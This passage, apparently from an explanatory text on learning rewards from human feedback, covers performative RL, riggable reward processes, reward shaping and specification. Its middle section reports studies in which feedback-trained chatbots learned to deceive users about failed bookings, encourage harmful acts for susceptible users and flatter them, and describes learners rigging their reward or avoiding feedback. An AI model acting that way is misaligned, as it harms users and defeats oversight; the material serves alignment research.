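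The idea comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies predictions that change the data they are meant to predict. It proves that retraining converges if the data's response to the model is below a threshold, and that no higher threshold guarantees convergence. Mandal and colleagues need two similar conditions to prove convergence for reinforcement learning.

One is that the environment must respond smoothly. If d lists how often the learner takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, a change in d may change the rewards by at most ε_r times as much. A similar limit ε_p applies to the transition probabilities. The other condition is that the learner must maximise its reward minus a penalty, (λ/2)‖d‖², which is smaller when its visits are more evenly spread. For a problem with S states, retraining converges if

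λ > 12 · S^1.5 · (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

The right-hand side divided by λ acts like k in the coffee example. If this ratio is below 1, the distance to the stable policy shrinks by a constant factor each round.

This condition is very demanding. In the three-state corridor with γ = 0.9, if the teacher changes only the rewards, with ε_r = 0.01, the penalty weight λ must exceed about 12,500, while no reward is larger than 1. A learner with such a penalty would mostly spread its visits evenly and almost ignore the teacher.

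Weaker penalties can be enough in practice. Mandal and colleagues simulated a learner moving through a grid with other agents that could overrule its moves and that adjusted to its latest policy. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the agents responded smoothly, but never when they responded sharply to small differences. With the response held fixed, retraining converged only if the penalty was large enough. None of these agents were people, and nobody seems to have measured ε_r for a human teacher.

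People also tend to change gradually, whereas this model assumes that the environment depends only on the latest policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its previous state as well. One method in the paper deploys the same policy several times before retraining, which gives the environment time to respond.

A stable policy may still be worse than another policy the learner could have chosen. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, which we can think of as a music player choosing between songs a and b. The more often it plays a, the more the listener tires of a and enjoys b. If p is the share of plays that go to a, the rewards are 0.5 − 0.2p for a and 0.5 + 0.2p for b.

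Always playing song b is stable, since both songs are then worth 0.5 and switching gains nothing. Playing song a a quarter of the time would be better, because song a is then worth 0.45 and song b 0.55, for an average of 0.525. But a learner that retrained at that point would switch to song b completely, because it is worth more, and lose the benefit of variety.

Mandal and colleagues call a policy "performatively optimal" if no other policy earns more reward when each is judged in the environment it produces. They show that the gap between the stable and the optimal policy closes as the environment responds less to the policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that earlier methods reach only stable policies, and aims for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one.

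When the environment is a person's standard, though, a performatively optimal policy may not be what anyone should want. In Bob's case, two policies are stable. If the system does nothing, he keeps his original standard, and doing nothing is best by that standard. If it always shows him conspiracy content, he keeps the influenced standard, and showing the content is best by that one. In the long run, doing nothing earns 10 per step and showing the content earns 100, so the performatively optimal policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and a better optimiser would be more likely to find it.

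### Taking away the incentive to steer

Another approach is to design the reward-learning process so that the learner can't gain by steering the result. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions for this.

In one example, a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a reward function. The banker's reward function is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor's yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the reward function, so the child asks the mother to get the higher reward.

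A learning process is "unriggable" if the learner's actions can't change the average, over possible outcomes, of the reward function it ends up with. It is "uninfluenceable" if facts about the world already determine the reward function, or at least its probabilities, so the learner's actions can only reveal it.

| What the child knows about the parents | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|
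| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Yes | No |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program gets a reward if it wins. Before the toss, it can switch the reward to the other side's win. White and black are equally likely to be the rewarded side either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program does best to make the switch.

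A riggable process can even lead the learner to choose an action that is worse under every reward function. If asking the mother costs the child 1 point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point available for becoming a doctor. Asking the father would have been better under either function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind.

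They also tested a version of the example with Q-learning on a small grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. Until the learner asked one of them, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right. It learned to avoid its parents and take the banker's money, which earned 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. A teacher would see a learner that avoids asking for feedback because the answer would lower its score.

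Armstrong and colleagues address this problem by tying the reward function to what would have happened under some fixed policy. For example, a designer could tell a learner to maximise the reward that someone would have written down in an hour if nobody had switched the learner on. The learner can still interfere with what the person actually writes, but it gains nothing by doing so.

This has a serious drawback. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable", so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. A live teacher's corrections are one such modification, and the coffee machine example shows what could happen without them. A machine designed to serve what the person would have wanted if they had never used it would serve 1 spoonful. The person would get used to that and come to want 1.5, but the machine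 would keep serving 1 however often they complained.

An uninfluenceable process would not have helped Derek either. His assistant could learn his original ambition perfectly, without influencing the result, and still make him miserable by acting on it.

### What chatbots learn from users' approval

A learner can also win approval by misleading people, without changing what they want. For example, a user may give a chatbot a thumbs-up because it claims to have booked a flight when the booking failed. One way to distinguish misleading someone from changing their preferences is to imagine giving the person all the facts and asking again. The user would withdraw the thumbs-up, but the influenced Bob would still approve. A DR-MDP doesn't make this distinction by itself, because its cognitive states include beliefs as well as preferences.

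Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from users played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users and the models playing them rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings they tested.

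| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do | Why this won approval |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Encourage violence, theft or drug use | The user already wanted to do it |
| Booking | Claim success after an error, or talk the user out of the trip | The user couldn't see the error |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with extreme views | The user already held them |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks | The user tried it, enjoyed it and gave higher ratings |

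In the first three settings, the chatbot exploited what users already approved of or couldn't see. Only the last setting resembles Bob's case, because the user starts out undecided and the chatbot's advice changes what they do and how they rate it afterwards. But the experimenters built the good experience into the simulation, a setup they call unrealistic. So the study is much better evidence that chatbots learn to exploit approval than that they learn to change what people want.

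Williams and colleagues also varied the share of therapy users who would reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It gave harmful encouragement only to them and treated everyone else appropriately, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the problem. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also often failed to detect the harmful chatbots.

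Attempts to prevent the problem worked only partly. Mixing safety data into the training had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from training often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about the booking to discouraging the user from making one, which is harder to notice.

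These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, which would allow more time to change a person's mind, but the training was too unstable to produce a significant increase in harmful behaviour.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, provided some evidence from real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

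Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company released it, then began to withdraw it within days. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The episode supports one of Williams and colleagues' assumptions, that real people sometimes reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, but it provides little evidence about whether the chatbot changed anyone's standards. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and compare them with similar people who used a different version.

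### When people want to be influenced

People often welcome influence. A piano teacher has failed if pupils still can't hear a wrong note after five years, and people go to therapists partly to change how they see things. If the number in the coffee example stood for hours of piano practice per week, many people would be glad to settle at 2 instead of 1. A rule against all influence would therefore make a tutoring program useless.

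Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but exercise gives her energy, and then she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. The rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, so a formula that uses only those numbers can't support the view that the trainer should nudge Diana but that nobody should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

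One objection is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as conspiracy theories being false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but they doubt that designers could get all the relevant information from people in practice.

ParetoUD allows some welcome influence. For example, it allows a reading tutor's lessons if they rate at least as highly as no lessons by the pupil's present standard and by all the later ones. But it rules out nudging Diana, because her tired self objects. It can also permit more doubtful influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an assistant can get a man called Charlie to drink more water by making him anxious about dehydration. ParetoUD allows this, and they mark the result as hard to assess.

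They suggest that reward functions might also rate changes from one standard to another. Diana could then rate becoming someone who likes exercise highly, even though she dislikes being nudged, and the original Bob could rate becoming a conspiracy theorist low. This would let people say in advance which influence they want. But the influenced Bob might well be grateful for the change, so the designer would still have to decide whether his rating of it should count.

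## What should the agent be told to optimise?

A designer has to decide whether the person is specifying a policy, a reward function or a goal before deciding whose ratings count. In the corridor, the policy is "right in A, right in B", and the reward function might give 1 for entering Goal and 0 for every other step. A goal is an outcome, "be at Goal as soon as possible", and the learner has to work out the steps.

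All three lead to the same walk until something changes. Suppose a cupboard falls across the corridor, so the only way to Goal is through a side room. The goal still applies in the side room, where the policy has no instruction.

A reward function can describe a goal, by giving 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise, or a policy, by giving 1 for each correct step. Knox and Stone point out that feedback given to a far-sighted learner can convey a policy, a goal or a mix of the two. They tested which of these their learners had picked up.

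### Blocking the usual path

The learners came from the continuing version of the 30-cell maze, where reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start. Knox and Stone kept only those that had reached the goal five times in under 300 steps, so every learner in the tests already had a good route.

In the first test, each learner started in turn from ten cells off the shortest path and had 100 steps each time to reach the goal. Learners trained with a higher discount factor γ reached it more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 learners reached it from all ten cells, some of which they may never have visited in training.

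The experimenters then put an obstacle on the shortest path, two cells below the goal. This changed the best policy but not the goal. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 learners found another route to the goal. Only 1 of 14 did at γ = 0.9, and 1 of 12 at γ = 1, which is a poor setting for an endless task. None of those trained at γ below 0.9 did. Fisher's exact test comparing 0.99 with 0.9 gives p ≈ 0.02, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

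From the same feedback, an agent can learn the goal at one γ but only a route at another. Suppose the corridor has a side room C, with a door from B and another to Goal, and Goal leads back to A. The teacher has given +1 for each step right and −1 for each step left, and once gave −0.5 for entering C. The teacher has given no feedback on the step from C to Goal, so its predicted feedback is 0. Then the way from B to Goal is blocked, and bumping into the obstacle also counts as 0, as in Knox and Stone's test.

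A myopic learner in B compares 0 for bumping with −0.5 for entering C, and bumps forever. A far-sighted learner also counts the +1 it will get for stepping right in A after passing through Goal. Going round and round through C is worth

(γ² − 0.5) / (1 − γ³)

to a learner in B. This is above 0 when γ is above about 0.71, so at γ = 0.9 the learner takes the detour. The teacher never taught it to. But if the teacher had punished steps left by only 0.5, the learner would have done better still by pacing between A and B. Positive circuits like this may be one reason why 10 of the 19 learners failed.

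Teaching a goal generalises better than teaching a policy because the learner can combine the goal with knowledge of where each action leads. A learner taught a policy needs a separate instruction for every cell, unless cells happen to be similar enough for an instruction to carry over. The advantage of teaching a goal depends on knowing where actions lead. Knox and Stone's planner had a correct map of the maze, but a learner without one would have to explore before it could find a detour.

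Knox and Stone admit that the off-path test is confounded, because different discount factors may have led the learners to spend different amounts of time in the tested cells. A learner that wandered more in training would have received feedback in more places, and might do well there without having learned anything about the goal. Replanning from each trainer's feedback with several values of γ would help separate the two explanations, because the experience would be the same for every γ.

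### Routes the teacher never pictured

Knox and Stone hope that a learner given a goal could find a policy "far superior" to the one its trainer had in mind. But it could also find a policy the trainer would have forbidden. For example, if the shortest detour crosses a freshly varnished floor, a learner given only the goal will take it.

Even in a very small task, a standard goal reward may not quite produce the wanted behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) used a four-by-three grid with a flag, a fire and a wall, where the robot slipped sideways 35% of the time. Two policies counted as acceptable, both extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they steered in a direction from which no slip could land the robot in it, and relied on slips to make progress. With a reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, the policies that Q-learning found still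 differed slightly from the acceptable ones, on average over 50 runs. Q-learning quickly found an acceptable policy when given a reward function built from the two.

The built reward had an unfair advantage in speed because it contained much more information. But the comparison also shows that "get to the flag and avoid the fire" left out how much risk to take on the way, which the designer cared about. Abel and colleagues add that a goal alone doesn't rank failures. Walking into the fire and standing still both fail to reach the flag, but few people would consider them equally bad.

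### A preference that no reward can express

If a goal leaves too much out, a designer might instead list exactly which policies are acceptable and then look for a reward function that makes them best. Abel and colleagues prove that sometimes no such reward function exists.

Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and an office, and in each room it either plays music or stays quiet. Its owner wants music in exactly one room and doesn't mind which. Let k be the extra reward for music over quiet in the kitchen, and m the same for the office. Playing music in either room alone must earn more than staying quiet in both, so k and m must both be positive. But then adding music in the second room raises the return, so the best policy is to play it in both.

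With k = m = 1, γ = 0.9 and a start in the kitchen, the returns are:

| Where the robot plays music | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | No | 0 |
| Kitchen only | Yes | 5.26 |
| Office only | Yes | 4.74 |
| Both rooms | No | 10 |

Other reward values would not help, and Abel and colleagues show that changing γ or how actions lead from room to room wouldn't either. The owner's preference divides four policies into two good ones and two bad ones, so it has no cycle like the one in the majority preferences among three replies. The difficulty is that a reward function scores each room separately, but whether music is right in one room depends on what the robot does in the other.

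Abel and colleagues' second counterexample, in which a teacher cares what the learner would do in a state it never reaches, is less troubling. No reward function can distinguish two policies that differ only in that state, because both earn the same return from the start state. A designer who cares about such states, as Knox and Stone cared about their off-path cells, can begin some runs in them.

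For finite problems, Abel and colleagues give an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward function exists. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are its discounted visits to each state and action. These weights don't depend on the rewards, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. The inequalities only need to compare each acceptable policy with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.

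They ran this method on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in problems with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets probably don't resemble what people want, so this doesn't show how often a real teacher would have this problem.

Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A reward function designed for one maze may therefore stop describing the task if a wall moves.

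### Adding memory

The music problem is solved if the state includes what the robot did in the previous room. The reward can then be 1 whenever the robot's choice differs from its previous one, and 0 otherwise. A robot that plays music only in the kitchen or only in the office receives 1 at every step after the first. A robot that plays it in both rooms, or in neither, receives 0.

*Rewarding Behaviors* presents an algorithm that automates this kind of conversion, turning a reward that depends on history into an ordinary one over a larger set of states. But remembering one on-or-off choice doubles the number of states, and remembering the last 20 multiplies it by about a million. Q-learning would have to try every action in every one of those states, and a teacher who labels actions would have far more situations to cover.

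In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain what goes wrong without the memory. They prove that a reward function can represent preferences over histories (records of what happened) exactly when five conditions hold. Four are the classic conditions for maximising expected utility, one of which rules out cycles. The fifth is that if someone prefers one future to another, putting the same step in front of both may weaken that preference but must not reverse it. The robot's owner breaks this condition, because they prefer quiet in the office after music in the kitchen, but music in the office after quiet in the kitchen. The theorem allows the discount factor to vary from step to step, so it covers more kinds of reward maximisation than the fixed γ used so far.

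Another remedy is to use several reward functions at once. Miura (2023) shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that this can single out every set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases. For the robot, one function could count music and another quiet, with a required return of at least 4 on each. The two acceptable policies each score 5.26 on one function and 4.74 on the other, so they pass. The unacceptable ones score 10 on one and 0 on the other, so they fail. The result is limited to deterministic policies. A robot that tossed a coin in each room would also pass, with a score of 5 on both functions, although it would often play music in both rooms or neither.

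A live teacher might not need either remedy. Suppose the owner praises music in the kitchen when the office is mostly quiet and scolds it when the office mostly has music, and judges music in the office by the same rule, based on the kitchen. If the robot plays music 60% of the time in the kitchen and 30% in the office, this feedback raises the kitchen's share and lowers the office's until only the kitchen has music. The convergence proof for COACH doesn't apply, because no fixed reward function fits this preference, but an update that follows the feedback still moves the robot to an acceptable policy. Feedback that depends on the learner's policy can therefore convey a target that no fixed reward over the two rooms can. However, because the target exists only in the owner's head, nobody can check a trained robot against it without asking them.

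### Hints that leave the task alone

Often a task already has a reward, and the person gives extra reward only to help the learner find it sooner. Engineers call this shaping, and it can easily change the task by accident. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The program drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point.

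In Klassen's simplified version, a bicycle moves along a row of four positions. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal at the end earns 100. A helper adds 3 for each move forward. Going forward and back now earns 2 − 1 = 1, and without discounting the bicycle can keep collecting this reward indefinitely. If the helper also subtracts 3 for each move back, the round trip earns −2, the same as without the hints.

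Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for each step from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards along a run of T steps that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

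Each bracket's first term cancels the second term of the next bracket, just as the values did with frozen advantage feedback. All that remains of this telescoping sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, setting the final state's potential to 0 removes the term. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which the learner can't affect. The ranking of policies stays the same, so the same policies remain optimal. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also remain just as close to optimal.

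A good potential can still make learning much easier. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, one such potential is each state's value under the best policy, which is 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0 for Goal.

| Step | Task reward | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in A | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Into the wall in A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Right in B | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Left in B | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |

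The correct step now has the highest immediate reward in both cells, so even a myopic learner would go to Goal. The totals are the optimal advantages, which people seem to approximate when they compare clips by regret.

A designer who already knew these values would not need a learner, so in practice the potential is a guess. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time and each gives a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. How much a guess helps depends on the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal gains in training speed on a humanoid robot, though the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling than ordinary shaping terms.

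### Hints can't change the target

The guarantee also limits what the teacher can convey with this kind of feedback. Suppose the teacher wants the learner to wait in A while painters work on Goal, and tries to convey this by giving A a potential of 10 and B a potential of 0. Each step spent waiting in A then gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, for a discounted total of −10 over an endless wait. Going to Goal gives −10 for leaving A and then 0.9 for arriving, for a total of −9.1. Going to Goal is still better by 0.9, as it was before, and the difference would be the same with any potential the teacher chose.

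An ordinary bonus does change the target. If the teacher adds 0.1 for every step spent waiting in A, waiting forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, more than the 0.9 for going to Goal.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, describes a result by Wiewiora that clarifies the limitation. In Q-learning with a table, adding a potential affects behaviour in the same way as starting each entry at its state's potential, provided that the learner picks actions by comparing entries within a state. Potential-based feedback therefore acts as an initial guess about values, which later experience corrects.

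A designer therefore has to know whether a person's feedback is a hint about the task or a change to it. Suppose a user presses a key to scold a robot for crossing the varnished floor. They could mean that this route is slow or that the floor must stay clean. In the first case, the designer should treat the scolding as a potential, because the robot should ignore the hint if the route turns out to be fast. In the second, the scolding has to change the reward function, because the robot should avoid the floor however fast the route is.

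Raw human feedback rarely has the form of a potential. If it did, the extra rewards around any loop would sum to zero as γ approaches 1, but nearly all of Ho and colleagues' participants gave feedback that added up to a positive reward around some loop. Adding such feedback to the task's reward can therefore change the task, even when the person only wanted to help. It is safer to ask people how promising each state looks, use their answers as potentials, and have the program compute the differences. Mistakes in their answers could then slow learning, but they would not make a loop more rewarding than it is under the task's own reward.

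### When the hints change during training

A person's view of how promising a state is will probably change as they watch. *A Unified Framework* describes an extension by Devlin and Kudenko that allows for this. If Φₖ is the potential in force at step k, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

The learner uses the old potential for the state it leaves and the new one for the state it enters, s′. It uses the same potential when it leaves s′ on the next step, so the two terms cancel as before. The sum along a run is again a constant plus a term that vanishes or that the learner can't affect, so the optimal policies stay the same.

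The version numbers matter because a rating can change while the learner is moving. Suppose the teacher's rating of B drops from 1 to 0.4 while the learner is on its way there. With γ = 0.9, a program that still used the old rating for the arrival would add 0.9 to the learner's reward and then subtract only 0.36 (after discounting) when it left, for a net gain of 0.54. If the rating recovered whenever the learner went away and dropped whenever it came back, the learner could collect this gain repeatedly, which would recreate the positive circuit.

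Programs that store old experience can break the guarantee in a similar way if they keep the recorded potential for the state the learner left but recompute the potential for the state it entered from a later version. Recomputing both from the current version avoids this, much as PEBBLE recalculates stored rewards after each refit. The learner then faces a series of fixed shaping problems, each with the right optimal policies. The theorem doesn't show that a neural network will learn well from such a series, and *A Unified Framework* leaves open how the speed at which the hints change relates to the stability of learning.

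The problem is harder when the person's ratings depend on the learner's policy. *A Unified Framework* warns that any guarantee would then hold only for an enlarged problem whose state includes the learner's policy or estimates. Such a guarantee would not imply that the optimal policies of the original task stay the same. This would apply to teachers who judged the virtual dog's steps by its earlier behaviour.

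All these results require a task reward that stays fixed while the hints change. When a company trains a chatbot on a reward model and keeps retraining that model on new ratings, there is usually no separate task reward, so any change in the ratings can change what the chatbot is trained to optimise. *A Unified Framework* classes this as replacing the reward rather than shaping it, and notes that asking whether the original optimal policies remain optimal is then meaningless without an explicit link to an original task.

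### What a specification has to include

A number for each step leaves much of this open, so the designer has to write the rest down. For a robot that carries parcels along an office corridor, the specification might read:

- The office manager decides what counts as good behaviour, even when someone else holds the controller.
- The standard is the one she wrote down before training. She may revise it on the first of each month, and the old version applies until then.
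- A key press marks the last step as right or wrong. Silence means nothing.
- The robot succeeds if it delivers 95 of 100 test parcels without crossing a wet floor, according to the recipients and a floor sensor. In 20 of the tests, someone blocks the usual route.

The first line matters because people disagree. Training the robot on everyone's pooled key presses would push it towards a compromise that the manager might not accept, and whoever pressed most often would have the most influence.

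The second line specifies which version of her standard applies. A lot can depend on this choice when the robot can influence her, as Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives show. Monthly revision is a compromise, because it lets her correct a mistake but also lets her get used to the robot's habits and write them into the standard. Rereading the first version each time might help.

The designer can use the third line to choose a suitable algorithm. Here the key presses are labels, so the robot should neither add them up as rewards nor treat them as potentials. The people pressing the keys also need to know the rule, including what not pressing a key means.

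The last line is there because feedback can't be used to judge whether training on it has worked. In Knox and Stone's simulated car, for example, higher predicted feedback was associated with worse driving. Abel and colleagues measure a learner's progress by how close its policy is to an acceptable one, regardless of the reward it collects. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer's preferences to depend on things the agent never observes, and a test can depend on them too. For example, a booking chatbot should pass only if the airline has a reservation, regardless of what the user was led to believe.

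The test may also prove incomplete. If the robot delivers 98 parcels but frightens the receptionist, the manager will want to add a line about that to the test. She can then run the new test on the same robot before anyone gives it more feedback.
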